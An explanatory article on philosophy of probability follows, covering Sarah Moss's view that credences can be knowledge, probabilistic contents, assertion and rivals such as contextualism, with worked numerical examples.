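# Probabilistic knowledge: whether a degree of belief can be something you know

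## Degrees of belief, propositions and knowledge

Probabilistic knowledge is knowledge that consists in having a suitable degree of belief in something, as opposed to being sure of it. For example, a forecaster might have a 60 percent degree of belief that it will rain. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have assumed that her confidence could not itself be something she knows, in the way she knows her own address. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that it could, and her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) gives the fullest defence of the idea.

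Suppose someone says "AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely", and a friend asks, "Do you know that?" The friend could be asking any of these things:

- Does the speaker know that a catastrophe will happen? She doesn't, and she never claimed to.
- Does she know that the world itself has a one-in-five tendency to go that way, as a radioactive atom has a definite tendency to decay within the hour?
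- Does she know how often comparable technologies have ended in disaster?
- Does she know that the available evidence supports a catastrophe to degree 0.2?
- Does she know how confident some person or group is, perhaps herself, perhaps a panel of experts?
- Is her being about 20 percent confident itself a piece of knowledge?

Moss's thesis concerns the last question. The others ask about ordinary facts, some of which involve numbers, so it is unsurprising that people can sometimes know them. MacFarlane (2019) similarly observes in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* that hardly anyone would deny we can know that snow is likely this week. He says the controversy begins only with Moss's account of what it is to believe this.

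### Knowledge and full belief

Her thesis joins two mostly separate traditions. The older one studies full belief. Its basic unit is the proposition, which is what an ordinary statement expresses, such as that Alyssa is a musician. Philosophers often model a proposition as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which the statement is true. On this model, learning that Alyssa is a musician means ruling out all the worlds in which she isn't.

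According to the textbook analysis, to know a proposition you must believe it, it must be true, and your belief must have adequate support, or "justification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the idea that philosophers ever widely accepted this analysis as something of a convenient fiction, but each of its conditions matters for what follows.

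Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can find out. If you flip a coin and never check it, it may be true that it landed heads even though nobody can tell. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question. A spectator who thinks the home team is most likely to win, but admits that they could well lose, does not believe outright that they will win. The justification requirement excludes guesses. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but he did not know that it would land tails.

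The three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described people looking for water on a hot day. They mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they happen to find water under a rock. They had good reason to believe there was water there, but their belief was true only by luck, so they didn't know it. Edmund Gettier published cases with the same structure in 1963, and philosophers have been trying ever since to state the missing condition. Many proposals require in some form that the belief could not easily have been false, but none has won general acceptance.

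A forecaster who is 60 percent confident of rain fails this test before truth or luck is considered, because she has no outright belief that it will rain. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, says the field standardly assumes that someone who only partly believes that it is raining cannot thereby know that it is.

### Credences and how they change

The other tradition, Bayesian epistemology, starts from partial belief. Its central notion is the credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bayesians hold that a person's credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Someone with credence 0.4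 that Jones smokes should therefore have credence 0.6 that Jones doesn't.

One traditional defence of coherence appeals to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* works through the case of a person who has credence 0.75 in some proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If credences fix the prices at which bets are acceptable, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out. The person has spent $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whatever happens. (People who hate betting are an obvious difficulty for the link between credences and prices, and some Bayesians prefer to defend coherence by appeal to accuracy.)

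Bayesians also have a rule for learning, called conditionalization. When you receive some evidence, and it is all the evidence you have received, you drop your credence in every possibility incompatible with it to zero. Then you scale up what remains by a common factor until it adds up to 1 again. Take a forecaster whose opinions about tomorrow, before and after she sees dark clouds in the morning, look like this:

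| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after seeing dark clouds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark clouds, rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dark clouds, no rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No dark clouds, rain | 0.1 | 0 |
| No dark clouds, no rain | 0.4 | 0 |

Her credence in rain starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The clouds eliminate the bottom two rows and leave a total of 0.5, so she divides the surviving numbers by 0.5, and her credence in rain rises to 0.6. In symbols, her new credence is her old conditional probability of rain given clouds:

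$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{clouds}) = \frac{P(\text{rain and clouds})}{P(\text{clouds})} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The ratio between the top two rows is 3 to 2 both before and after seeing the clouds. That seems right, since both possibilities include dark clouds and seeing the clouds is not evidence for one over the other.

These rules don't fix the numbers in the first column. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities when there is no reason to favour one, but this principle has long been controversial. Coherence alone rules out very little. Hájek and Lin (2017) point out in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that a perfectly coherent person can be highly confident that an evil demon is deceiving her. One person could put AI catastrophe at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and both could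 be coherent and update flawlessly on everything they read.

The formalism also doesn't distinguish between matching credences that have different grounds. Imagine two forecasters with credence 0.6 in rain, one because she has studied the pressure charts and the other because of a dream. Their credences could match on every question about the weather. If these were full beliefs, an epistemologist would say that the first forecaster knows something and the second doesn't. According to Hájek and Lin, Bayesians talk mainly about rationality, hardly mention justification, and have shown very little interest in the problem of luck that has occupied other epistemologists since Gettier. Bayesians can criticise the dreamer, for example by saying that her evidence does not support her credence, but they have had no use for the concept of knowledge in doing so. Smartt (2019), in *From Outside of Ethics*,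 calls this a serious problem for an approach that is supposed to be epistemology.

### Four probabilities of one coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Splitting the physical concept into chances and frequencies is useful because a person can have good information about one and none about the other.

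Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look. It has landed tails. Gus, who saw the previous four tosses come up tails, feels that heads is overdue.

Gus's credence in heads is 0.8, which is a fact about Gus. Ann doesn't believe that a coin can be overdue to land heads, and her credence is 0.5.

The chance of heads is a feature of the coin and its surroundings. People usually say it was 0.5 before the toss. (Coin tosses may be too mechanical to involve real chance. A radium atom is a clearer example, with a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.) Now that the coin has landed tails, the outcome is settled, and on the usual view the chance of heads is 0. Nobody in the room is in a position to know this.

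A frequency is a proportion within some group of cases, so it depends on which group one counts. The frequency of heads is 0 among the last five tosses, but it will be close to a half among a thousand tosses of coins like this one.

The evidential probability of heads is the degree to which a body of evidence supports heads, regardless of what anyone concludes from it. The evidence in the room is that the coin is fair, that earlier tosses don't influence later ones, and that nobody has seen the result. This supports heads to degree 0.5, so Gus is overconfident. If Ann lifts her hand and looks, her evidence will support tails almost completely, while Gus's will stay the same.

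Ann's credence of 0.5 seems exactly right, but it can't be a belief that the chance of heads is now 0.5. She knows enough about coins to realise that this belief would be false, because the chance is by now either 0 or 1. Hájek and Lin make the same point about rain. Someone might give credence 0.7 to the hypothesis that the chance of rain is 1, and credence 0.3 to the hypothesis that it is 0. Her credence in rain is then 0.7, although she is certain that the chance of rain is not 0.7. So a credence is different from a belief about a chance, even though people who learn the chance of something usually adjust their credence to match it.

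### Why credences seemed unable to be knowledge

The traditional argument against counting credences as knowledge starts from the premise that only what is true can be known. Smartt gives the example of a credence of 0.6 that Amy is in Amsterdam. Either she is there or she isn't, and neither outcome seems to make the 0.6 true. The credence is 0.4 too low if she is there and 0.6 too high if she isn't, but these are differences in accuracy, which comes in degrees, whereas truth apparently does not. Easwaran (2018), reviewing Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge* under the same title, calls this the biggest worry about her project and asks in what sense it could be true that a restaurant is *probably* to the left when it is either to the left or to the right.

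Hájek and Lin's diagnosis is that the word "belief" is ambiguous. It can refer to the proposition someone believes, as when we call Joe's belief true, or to the state of believing it, as when we call his belief justified. "Credence" refers only to the state, so on this view a credence has nothing of its own to be true. Someone with credence 0.6 that Amy is in Amsterdam and someone with credence 0.1 have attitudes to the same proposition, so its truth can't be what makes 0.6 correct.

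Smartt also notes that a credence of 0.6 involves doubt, and that it sounds odd to say that someone knows that Amy is in Amsterdam but is uncertain whether she is there.

The point about uncertainty is the weaker of the two. A defender of probabilistic knowledge can agree that a person with credence 0.6 does not know that Amy is in Amsterdam. That person may still have no doubt that Amy is 60 percent likely to be there, just as a forecaster who has studied the charts all morning may be sure that the chance of rain is 60 percent.

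The argument from truth is much harder to dismiss. A reply has to find something for a credence to be right about other than the plain proposition. Ordinary speech suggests that this could be a probabilistic claim. In Easwaran's example, people call it true that the planet will probably warm by 1°C or more over the next hundred years, and false that it will probably warm by 10°C or more. They may be speaking loosely, or they may really be talking about chances or evidence. If neither is so, the probabilistic claim itself is true or false, and a theory of credence has to explain how.

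### Moss's thesis

Moss first argued that credences can be knowledge in a 2013 paper, *Epistemology Formalized*, which Hájek and Lin single out as a notable exception to the Bayesian neglect of Gettier's problem. Her 2018 book extends the idea into a theory of belief and language. Its central claim is that a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. The person with this credence knows a "probabilistic content", rather than the proposition that it is raining or any other proposition. Moss models a probabilistic content as a set of probability spaces (roughly, assignments of probability to sets of possible worlds). She treats knowing that it might be raining, or that it is probably cloudy if it is raining, in the same way.

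For Moss, as MacFarlane explains, believing that snow is likely is just having a high credence that it will snow. The believer doesn't also need an opinion about chances, frequencies, evidence or anyone's state of mind. A child who has never thought about any of these can believe that it will probably snow, just by being fairly confident that it will. Theorists use sets of probability spaces to describe such a belief, but on Easwaran's reading the believer doesn't have to grasp them.

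For Moss, to have a credence is to have a belief, as Greco puts it in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*. In an interview with Richard Marshall before the book came out, Moss said that even the phrase "degrees of belief" is misleading, because it suggests a weakened version of full belief, when a credence is a belief with a different kind of content. She hoped this view would let epistemologists who talk about knowledge and those who talk about credences work on the same problems.

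Pavese separates the claim that credences can be knowledge from the claim that they have probabilistic contents. Moss holds both but regards them as independent. A philosopher could treat a credence as a graded attitude to a plain proposition and still find a use for calling some credences knowledge, or could accept that credences have probabilistic contents and deny that anyone ever knows them. The two claims still support each other, since a credence with a content of its own at least has something that could be true.

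If Moss is right, the speaker who put AI catastrophe at 20 percent could in principle answer yes to her friend's question and add that she has no idea what the chance is.

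## What it is to believe that something is 20 percent likely

Philosophers disagree about what role the number 0.2 plays when someone thinks that AI catastrophe is 20 percent likely. Traditional Bayesians treat it as part of her attitude. On their view, she has a degree of confidence, or credence, of 0.2 in the plain proposition that there will be a catastrophe. Someone with a credence of 0.9 has a different attitude to the same proposition.

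Moss treats the number as part of the content of the belief. She thinks the two neighbours have the same attitude, belief, but one believes that a catastrophe is 0.2 likely and the other that it is 0.9 likely. Campbell-Moore and Konek (2019), in *Believing Probabilistic Contents*, describe the choice as one between a complex attitude to a simple content and a simple attitude to a complex content. Moss also denies that there is a scale of attitudes with full belief at the top. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical note on her book, cites this denial as a sign of how radical she is.

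### Contents made of probability spaces

As MacFarlane explains, a probabilistic content sorts states of information the way a proposition sorts possible worlds. Moss represents a state of information by a probability space, which consists of a set of possible worlds, a collection of sets of those worlds (the propositions that have a probability), and a function that assigns each of these propositions a number according to the rules of probability.

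A probabilistic content is a set of probability spaces. For example, the content that rain is 0.2 likely is the set of all spaces that give rain probability 0.2, however else they differ. A thinker whose opinions fit a single probability space believes a content when that space is in the set.

Suppose three forecasters leave open the same four possibilities for tomorrow, with these credences:

| Possibility | Nadia | Omar | Petra |
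| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudy, rain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cloudy, snow | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cloudy, dry | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clear, dry | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Which of them believe that rain is 0.2 likely, that rain is more likely than snow, and that if it is cloudy, rain is probable? Writing $p$ for the probability function of a space, and taking "probable" to mean more than 0.5, the contents are:

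$$\{p : p(\text{rain}) = 0.2\}$$

$$\{p : p(\text{rain}) > p(\text{snow})\}$$

$$\{p : p(\text{rain} \mid \text{cloudy}) > 0.5\}$$

Nadia believes all of them. She gives rain 0.20 and snow 0.05, so she believes that rain is 0.2 likely and that it is more likely than snow. She gives clouds 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30, so her credence in rain given clouds is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. (Moss's full account of conditionals lets context decide which possibilities to compare, but clouds and no clouds are the natural ones here.)

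Omar agrees with Nadia that rain is 0.2 likely and more likely than snow. But his credence in rain given clouds is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, so he does not believe that rain is probable if it is cloudy. Petra does believe this, since her credence in rain given clouds is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. She also thinks rain is more likely than snow, but she believes that rain is 0.3 likely, not 0.2.

People's degrees of belief are rarely this exact. Greco, for example, takes seriously the possibility that he will have grandchildren who live past 200, but says he would have a very hard time quantifying his uncertainty. To allow for such imprecise credences, Moss, like many others, represents a thinker with a set of probability spaces. The thinker believes a content when that content contains every space in the set.

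Suppose Leo can't decide between Nadia's opinions and Omar's, so his set contains both their spaces. He believes that rain is 0.2 likely and that it is more likely than snow, because Nadia and Omar agree on both points. He has no settled view on whether rain is probable if it is cloudy. He doesn't believe that it is probable, because Omar's space is not in the content of that belief, and he doesn't believe that it is improbable, because Nadia's space is not in the content of that belief. If he were torn between Nadia and Petra instead, he would believe that rain is probable if it is cloudy, but he would believe only that rain is at least 0.2 likely, not that it is 0.2 likely.

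### Certainty as a special case

The forecasters all rule out rain from a clear sky. Their certainty that it won't happen is an ordinary belief with no number in it, but Moss still gives it a probabilistic content, which is the set of all probability spaces whose domains contain only worlds where it does not rain from a clear sky. She calls such contents "nominally probabilistic". Whether a space belongs to the set doesn't depend on the probabilities inside it, so the content carries the same information as the plain proposition. Easwaran compares the relation between the two to that between a possible world and the set containing only that world.

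Other contents are "thoroughly probabilistic", and no single set of worlds can represent them. Easwaran's examples include the belief that there is more likely life on Mars than on Mercury, and the belief that floods of lava might have caused the extinction at the end of the Permian period. "Might" beliefs mention no number, but a single set of worlds can't represent them either. People who believe that it might snow all leave open at least one world where it snows, but they can disagree about which other worlds are open.

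So every belief, certain or uncertain, has the same type of content. This sets a very high standard for plain belief. Easwaran checked in several sources that Paris is the largest city in Europe, but he worries that he can't exclude every possibility in which London is larger. If he can't, strictly speaking he does not believe that Paris is the largest. Moss replies that ordinary reports of belief are loose speech, close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

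If contents are sets of probability spaces, it also follows that "it will rain" and "it will not rain" no longer cover all the options between them. Every world is either one where it rains or one where it doesn't, but a probability space that gives rain 0.2 belongs to the nominal content of neither sentence.

### The case for moving the probability

Moss's main argument is that her account needs fewer kinds of attitude. A theorist who keeps the content of belief simple needs many. Finding rain likely is an attitude to one proposition, finding rain more likely than snow relates two, and finding rain as likely as snow given clouds relates three. Moss puts the probabilities in the content, so she needs only belief. A Bayesian might reply that a single probability function already fixes all these attitudes, so they were never separate mental states. That seems right, but people report beliefs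 one at a time, and we still need a theory of what each report attributes to the believer.

Moss also appeals to how people talk about beliefs. In an example from Campbell-Moore and Konek, two people both think that the Greenland ice sheet is between 60 and 90 percent likely to melt. One of them does some research and narrows this to between 70 and 80 percent. It is natural to say that this person now believes something the other doesn't. On Moss's view this is literally true, and the thing believed is a probabilistic content. A traditional Bayesian has to treat the remark as shorthand for a new attitude to the old proposition, which is less neat but not a serious problem.

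Moss and traditional Bayesians also explain irrationality differently. It is irrational to be 80 percent confident that it will rain and 80 percent confident that it won't. Moss can say that the two beliefs have inconsistent contents, because no probability function gives 0.8 to both rain and no rain. Traditional Bayesians can't explain the irrationality by the contents, which for them are just rain and no rain, since it is fine to have credence 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. They need a longer explanation, based on bets or accuracy.

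Easwaran accepted the argument from economy once he realised that it need not be about the metaphysics of belief. It doesn't require the mind to contain a "belief box" with sets of probability spaces in it. Bayesians already describe people with probability functions without expecting to find numbers in the brain, and Moss's contents are part of a description one level more abstract. On this reading, a forecaster whose opinions fit Nadia's column believes every content that her space belongs to just by having those opinions.

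This makes the content claim easier to accept but limits what it can explain. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) agree with Moss that the degree is part of the content, but unlike her, they think the content is about evidential probability. They object that a set of probability spaces doesn't determine when a belief is true. They say that if theorists used numbers to model what people believe, the number 5 could count as true in the same derivative sense.

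Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, doubts that belief explains credence. He grants for the sake of argument that having credence 0.2 in rain is equivalent to believing that the probability of rain is 0.2, provided that the probability claim is true or false only relative to a probability function. But ordinary beliefs represent the world as being one way or another, and this belief doesn't, so perhaps it can only be understood as a credence of 0.2. He adds that the number is conventional, since a scale from 0 to 100 would work just as well, and that what it measures is not itself numerical.

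Schwarz argues against Buchanan and Dogramaci, who want to analyse credence as a kind of belief. It is less clear that the argument threatens Moss's view. Buchanan and Dogramaci point out that she describes the relation between credences and probabilistic beliefs in various ways, sometimes as one determining the other. If she needs only that one determines the other, she can agree that credence comes first in the order of explanation.

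### Edgington's dog

Moss (2020), in *Replies to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek*, discusses Fido, a dog who sits near the children at dinner because he believes that they are more likely than the adults to drop food. Dorothy Edgington had worried that Moss's account makes this belief too sophisticated for a dog. Fido has no concept of probability, she points out, and he would seem to need one, and a good deal of self-awareness, to believe a probabilistic content. The traditional model avoids this difficulty because it only requires Fido to be more confident that the children will drop food than that the adults will.

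Moss answers that her account is no more demanding for Fido than older accounts of belief. Philosophers have long used sets of possible worlds to represent what people believe, and nobody infers that you need the concept of a possible world to believe that Jones smokes. For the same reason, she says, you don't need probability concepts to believe what a set of probability spaces represents.

Edgington could press the point by comparing probability to smoking instead of to possible worlds. You presumably need the concept of smoking to believe that Jones smokes, and Moss insisted on putting probability in the content of the belief. Moss's best response is probably that a set of spaces, unlike a sentence, has no part that stands for probability and that Fido would have to grasp. Fido counts as having the belief because his confidence is higher for the children than for the adults. This looks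 like a good answer, though it leaves very little difference between the two models when they are applied to dogs.

### Expressive power and coherence

Campbell-Moore and Konek defend Moss's framework without appealing to knowledge. They represent a person's whole state of opinion as the set of all the probabilistic contents she believes, each of which is a set of probability functions. They argue that this approach can represent at least as many kinds of opinion as any other current model of imprecise credence.

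A football fan might think that her team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. One simple model records only the lowest and highest probability that she allows for each outcome. Her comparisons put a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss also fit those limits, and they make a draw likelier than a win, so the limits don't capture her opinion that a win is at least as likely as a draw. In Moss's framework, she simply believes the content $\{p : p(\text{win}) \geq p(\text{draw})\}$.

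Another model lists the bets that a person finds desirable. Suppose one person knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, and another person knows nothing about the coin's bias. Both want only those bets that pay off whichever way the coin lands, so their lists are identical. Moss's framework separates them easily, because only the person who knows that the coin is double-sided believes the content $\{p : p(\text{heads}) = 1 \text{ or } p(\text{tails}) = 1\}$. (Newer models based on choices among several bets can also separate them.)

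A case about darts shows why Campbell-Moore and Konek use a set of sets, although a single set of spaces was enough for Leo. Someone thinks that her dart is more likely to land exactly on a thin line than on a bullseye the size of a point, but not by any positive amount. So she believes $\{p : p(\text{line}) > p(\text{bullseye})\}$ and, for every positive number $\varepsilon$, $\{p : p(\text{line}) - p(\text{bullseye}) < \varepsilon\}$. No ordinary probability function belongs to all of these contents. A single set of spaces contained in all of them would therefore be empty, but a set that lists each content she believes can still represent her beliefs.

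These examples support the formalism more than the philosophy behind it, because a traditional Bayesian could use the same sets of sets to describe a very complicated attitude to plain propositions.

The dart player is also a problem for Moss, because the player's beliefs are jointly inconsistent but not obviously irrational. (Moss could make them consistent by allowing infinitely small probabilities.) Campbell-Moore and Konek therefore ask what is wrong with believing inconsistent contents, and they look for an answer in betting. Someone who believes both that rain is 0.8 likely and that no rain is 0.8 likely has the same problem as the bettor with credences 0.75 and 0.30. Each belief makes a bet attractive, and the two bets together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

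The theorem covers any finite collection of probabilistic beliefs. Each belief's content is enlarged by adding every average of its members and the limits of those averages. Someone who holds the beliefs is open to a Dutch book exactly when the enlarged contents have no member in common. This gives Moss a reason to condemn a large class of inconsistent beliefs, but the reason depends on an argument about bets, which her appeal to inconsistency was supposed to make unnecessary.

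The theorem also does not cover some inconsistent beliefs. Someone who thinks that her train is more likely than not to be on time, and also less likely than not, avoids a guaranteed loss because both enlarged contents include a probability of exactly 1/2. At worst, she will want bets that are certain to cancel out. Believing both that two coins are independent and that they are not doesn't lead even to bets that cancel out, because neither belief gives a person a reason to want any bet she wouldn't want anyway.

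## Asserting a probability

Moss holds that people assert the same probabilistic contents that they believe. To explain how, she adapts a model by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which Greco illustrates with two friends making weekend plans. At any point in their conversation, the friends take some things for granted. Stalnaker represents this "common ground" as the set of possible worlds compatible with it. To assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. Suppose one friend has seen a gloomy forecast and says that it will rain on Saturday. If the other accepts this, they rule out the worlds where Saturday is dry and plan around rain.

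Now suppose she says only that rain is more likely than not. Her friend accepts this too, and they decide to book a table indoors. But they haven't ruled out any kind of weather, so it isn't obvious which worlds to remove from the common ground. In Moss's version, the common ground is a set of probability spaces, and an accepted assertion removes some of them.

Say the friends start out agreeing only that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Their common ground is:

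$$\{p : 0.1 \leq p(\text{rain}) \leq 0.9\}$$

The content of "rain is more likely than not" is $\{p : p(\text{rain}) > 0.5\}$. When the friends accept it, they keep the spaces that are in both sets:

$$\{p : 0.5 < p(\text{rain}) \leq 0.9\}$$

The friends have discarded any space that gives rain a probability of 0.3, but they keep spaces that give it 0.6 and 0.8 because they haven't chosen between them. If she adds that the path will probably flood if it rains, they also discard every space in which $p(\text{flood} \mid \text{rain})$ is 0.5 or less. Every remaining space gives rain and a flood together a probability of more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the friends are now committed to a flood being more than 25 percent likely, though neither has mentioned that number.

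Someone who says that AI catastrophe is exactly 20 percent likely proposes ruling out far more spaces, keeping only those that give it a probability of exactly 0.2. Saying "about 20 percent" would also keep spaces that give it a probability slightly above or below 0.2.

Sometimes an assertion has to change the spaces in the common ground rather than just remove some of them. On Saturday morning one of the friends looks out of the window and says that it is raining. Every space in their common ground still includes dry worlds, so none belongs to the content of her remark, and removing every space outside that content would leave nothing. The friends could instead, for example, conditionalize each space on rain. Stalnaker's original model avoids this problem because each of his worlds already settles whether it rains.

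Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, discusses another problem with plain statements. If accepting "it is raining" meant giving rain a credence of 1, hearers would have to bet on rain at any odds, and they don't. She suggests that they accept the content for the purposes of the conversation, which is why it sounds wrong to reply "If it might not be raining, we should buy some sunglasses". When making decisions, they treat rain as certain if doing so would not change their preferences among the available options.

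### Whether "probably" describes evidence

The main rival view, contextualism, keeps Stalnaker's worlds. On this view, "it will probably rain" states the ordinary proposition that some body of evidence supports rain. Accepting the statement removes the worlds in which the evidence doesn't support rain. The view gets its name because the context of the conversation determines whose evidence is relevant. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, points out that for "might" it is surprisingly hard to say whose evidence that is. It could be the speaker's or that of everyone in the conversation, or it could include evidence that they could easily get but don't have yet.

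One argument against contextualism is that it gets the subject matter wrong. When someone says that it might be raining and you ask why, she talks about the weather, not about her state of information. Moss quotes a similar point from Jonathan Bennett, that people who assert conditionals are trying to convince you of a high probability, not of the fact that it is *their* probability. The argument is not decisive, because dark clouds are evidence of rain, and mentioning them is also a good way to defend a claim about what the evidence supports.

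Moss has a better argument, about a boy called Liem who likes green shirts. His father Eric has checked his shirt on 800 days and seen green on 500 of them. His friend Madeleine has checked on 8 days and seen green on 5. Neither has seen him today, and both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green. Eric can say "It is almost certainly the case that Liem is probably wearing green," but Madeleine can't, because she has seen too little. Eric can't be almost certain that the chance of green is high, because Liem is already dressed and Eric knows that the chance is now 0 or 1. Nor can the sentence just mean that Eric is almost certain his own evidence supports green, because Madeleine can be almost certain that hers does, and she still can't use the sentence.

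A contextualist could appeal to a different body of evidence, such as the evidence that someone who knew Liem's habits well would have. Eric can be almost certain that this evidence favours green, but Madeleine can't. That seems to fit the case, but hearers would have to identify the right imaginary expert for each sentence.

### Disagreement and forecasts

Contextualism has more trouble explaining disagreement between people who have different evidence. In a case that Moss adapts from Andy Egan, a criminal in Paris says that James Bond is unlikely to be in London. An eavesdropper in London, who has better information, mutters "No it's not", and adds that Bond is almost certainly there. If the criminal was describing his own evidence, he was right, and the eavesdropper has no reason to contradict him. If he was describing a body of evidence that includes the eavesdropper's, he wasn't justified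 in making the claim. On Moss's view, the criminal asserted a content that the eavesdropper's credences don't fit, and this is enough for disagreement.

*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* explains this differently. It holds that the criminal has not asserted anything, because to assert something is to present it as true, and credences are only more or less accurate. The criminal has made a hedged prediction, which also suggests that Bond is not in London, and the eavesdropper is contradicting that suggestion. If the criminal had said that it is "0.1 likely" that Bond is in London, "No it's not" would supposedly sound wrong, because he would have explicitly allowed that Bond might be there. "That's inaccurate, Bond is in London" would sound fine.

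On this view a probability statement is a forecast, and we grade it once we know the outcome. One possible score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, where lower is better. The criminal's 0.1 would score about 3.3 if Bond is in London and about 0.15 if he isn't. Making a forecast is a bit like delivering a verdict. You can reject the verdict "We find in favour of the plaintiff" while agreeing that the jury found that way.

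The linguistic evidence for this is shaky. If someone puts the probability of rain at 10 percent, "No it isn't, it's more like 90" seems an ordinary reply, even from a person who doesn't know whether it will rain. A defender of the forecast view also needs to explain sentences in which nobody makes a forecast. A person who says "If Bond is probably in London, we should stay in Paris" has not predicted anything about Bond. Comparing forecasts to verdicts doesn't help, because "if we find in favour of the plaintiff" describes a possible verdict without delivering one. If the sentence about Bond similarly describes a possible forecast, we have to ask whose forecast it is, which is the contextualist's problem again.

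### Supposing that it might be raining

Yalcin's argument, the best known against contextualism, also relies on "if" and "suppose". The sentence "It is not raining and it might be raining" sounds contradictory. So does "It is not raining and for all I know, it is raining", but the reason seems to be that nobody could sensibly assert it. The situation it describes is possible, and we can easily suppose it. But it hardly makes sense to suppose that it is not raining and it might be raining, which is odd if "might" just means "for all I know".

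Yalcin turns this into a dilemma:

- If "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" can be true together, we should be able to suppose that they are.
- If they can't, then whenever it might be raining, it is false that it is not raining. By classical logic, it follows that it is raining, which is absurd.

Moss's contents solve this problem. The content of "it is not raining" includes only probability spaces with no rainy worlds, and the content of "it might be raining" includes only spaces with at least one. No space belongs to both, so the two can't be supposed together. But "it might be raining" still doesn't entail "it is raining", because a space with both rainy and dry worlds belongs to the first and not the second. Yalcin finds the same kind of problem with "probably", and the same solution works.

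Moss admits that contextualism is right about some sentences. She imagines a military instructor who tells soldiers to burn the foliage whenever there might be snipers in it. He adds that they will have wasted a flamethrower "if there might be snipers and there are not snipers". This sentence makes sense, and its "might" is clearly about what the soldiers know. Moss concludes that "might" has several readings, and that we can use Yalcin's test and the eavesdropper test to identify which one a speaker is using. This is plausible, but it slightly weakens the case against contextualism, since contextualists now have an undisputed example of the reading they want to generalise. Greco doubts that they could give as unified a treatment as Moss does, though he remains officially agnostic.

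### Hidden partitions

If you don't know whether the snow ploughs went out, you can sensibly say, "Either the snow ploughs went out or there were probably many accidents." In Moss's theory, the first half has the content that the ploughs *certainly* went out, which you don't believe. You may not believe that there were probably many accidents either. MacFarlane uses an example like this to show why Moss needs more than sets of probability spaces to explain how you can still believe that one or the other holds.

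Moss's answer is that words like "or", "if", "might" and "probably" depend on a partition, which is a set of exclusive answers to some question. The context supplies the question. Here it is whether the ploughs went out. If you learned that they did, you would accept the first half of the sentence, and if you learned that they didn't, you would accept the second. You count as believing the whole because every answer would lead you to accept one half or the other. Her rules, in simplified form, are:

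| Sentence | Your credences fit it when |
| --- | --- |
| It might be that S | at least one answer would lead you to accept S |
| S or T | every answer would lead you to accept S or accept T |
| Probably S | the answers that would lead you to accept S have a total probability above 0.5 |
| If S, then T | every answer that would lead you to accept S would also lead you to accept T |

For simple statements, the partition makes no visible difference. If the question is whether it will rain, "probably it will rain" requires only a credence above 0.5 in rain.

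The partition matters more for a sentence like "Probably, if Jill jumps off the building, she will die". Moss imagines that Jill is on a roof where the fire department sometimes hangs a safety net. You are 90 percent sure that there is no net today and 95 percent sure that Jill is not suicidal, but you know that she might jump into a net for fun. With the same opinions about Jill and the net, you can say different things depending on the question being asked. If someone is asking about the net, the answer "there is no net" has a probability of 0.9 and leads you to accept that Jill will die if she jumps, so you can say that probably, if she jumps, she will die. If someone is asking about Jill's state of mind, the answer "she is not suicidal" has a probability of 0.95 and leads you to accept that she will live if she jumps, because she would only jump into a net. You can then say that probably,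 if she jumps, she will live.

To be confident in the conditional is thus to be confident in some plain proposition, such as that there is no net. In *Grading Modal Judgment*, Charlow (2018) calls this proposition a "proxy" for the conditional.

MacFarlane's own theory has no partitions, so "It might be probable that Kenny is here" means the same as "It is probable that Kenny is here". That seems wrong when we don't know whether Kenny finished his book, and he is probably here if he did and probably isn't if he didn't. MacFarlane thinks people who hear a difference are making an understandable mistake. Moss can say they are right, because one answer to whether he finished would make it probable that he is here. MacFarlane calls her approach elegant but has two objections to it.

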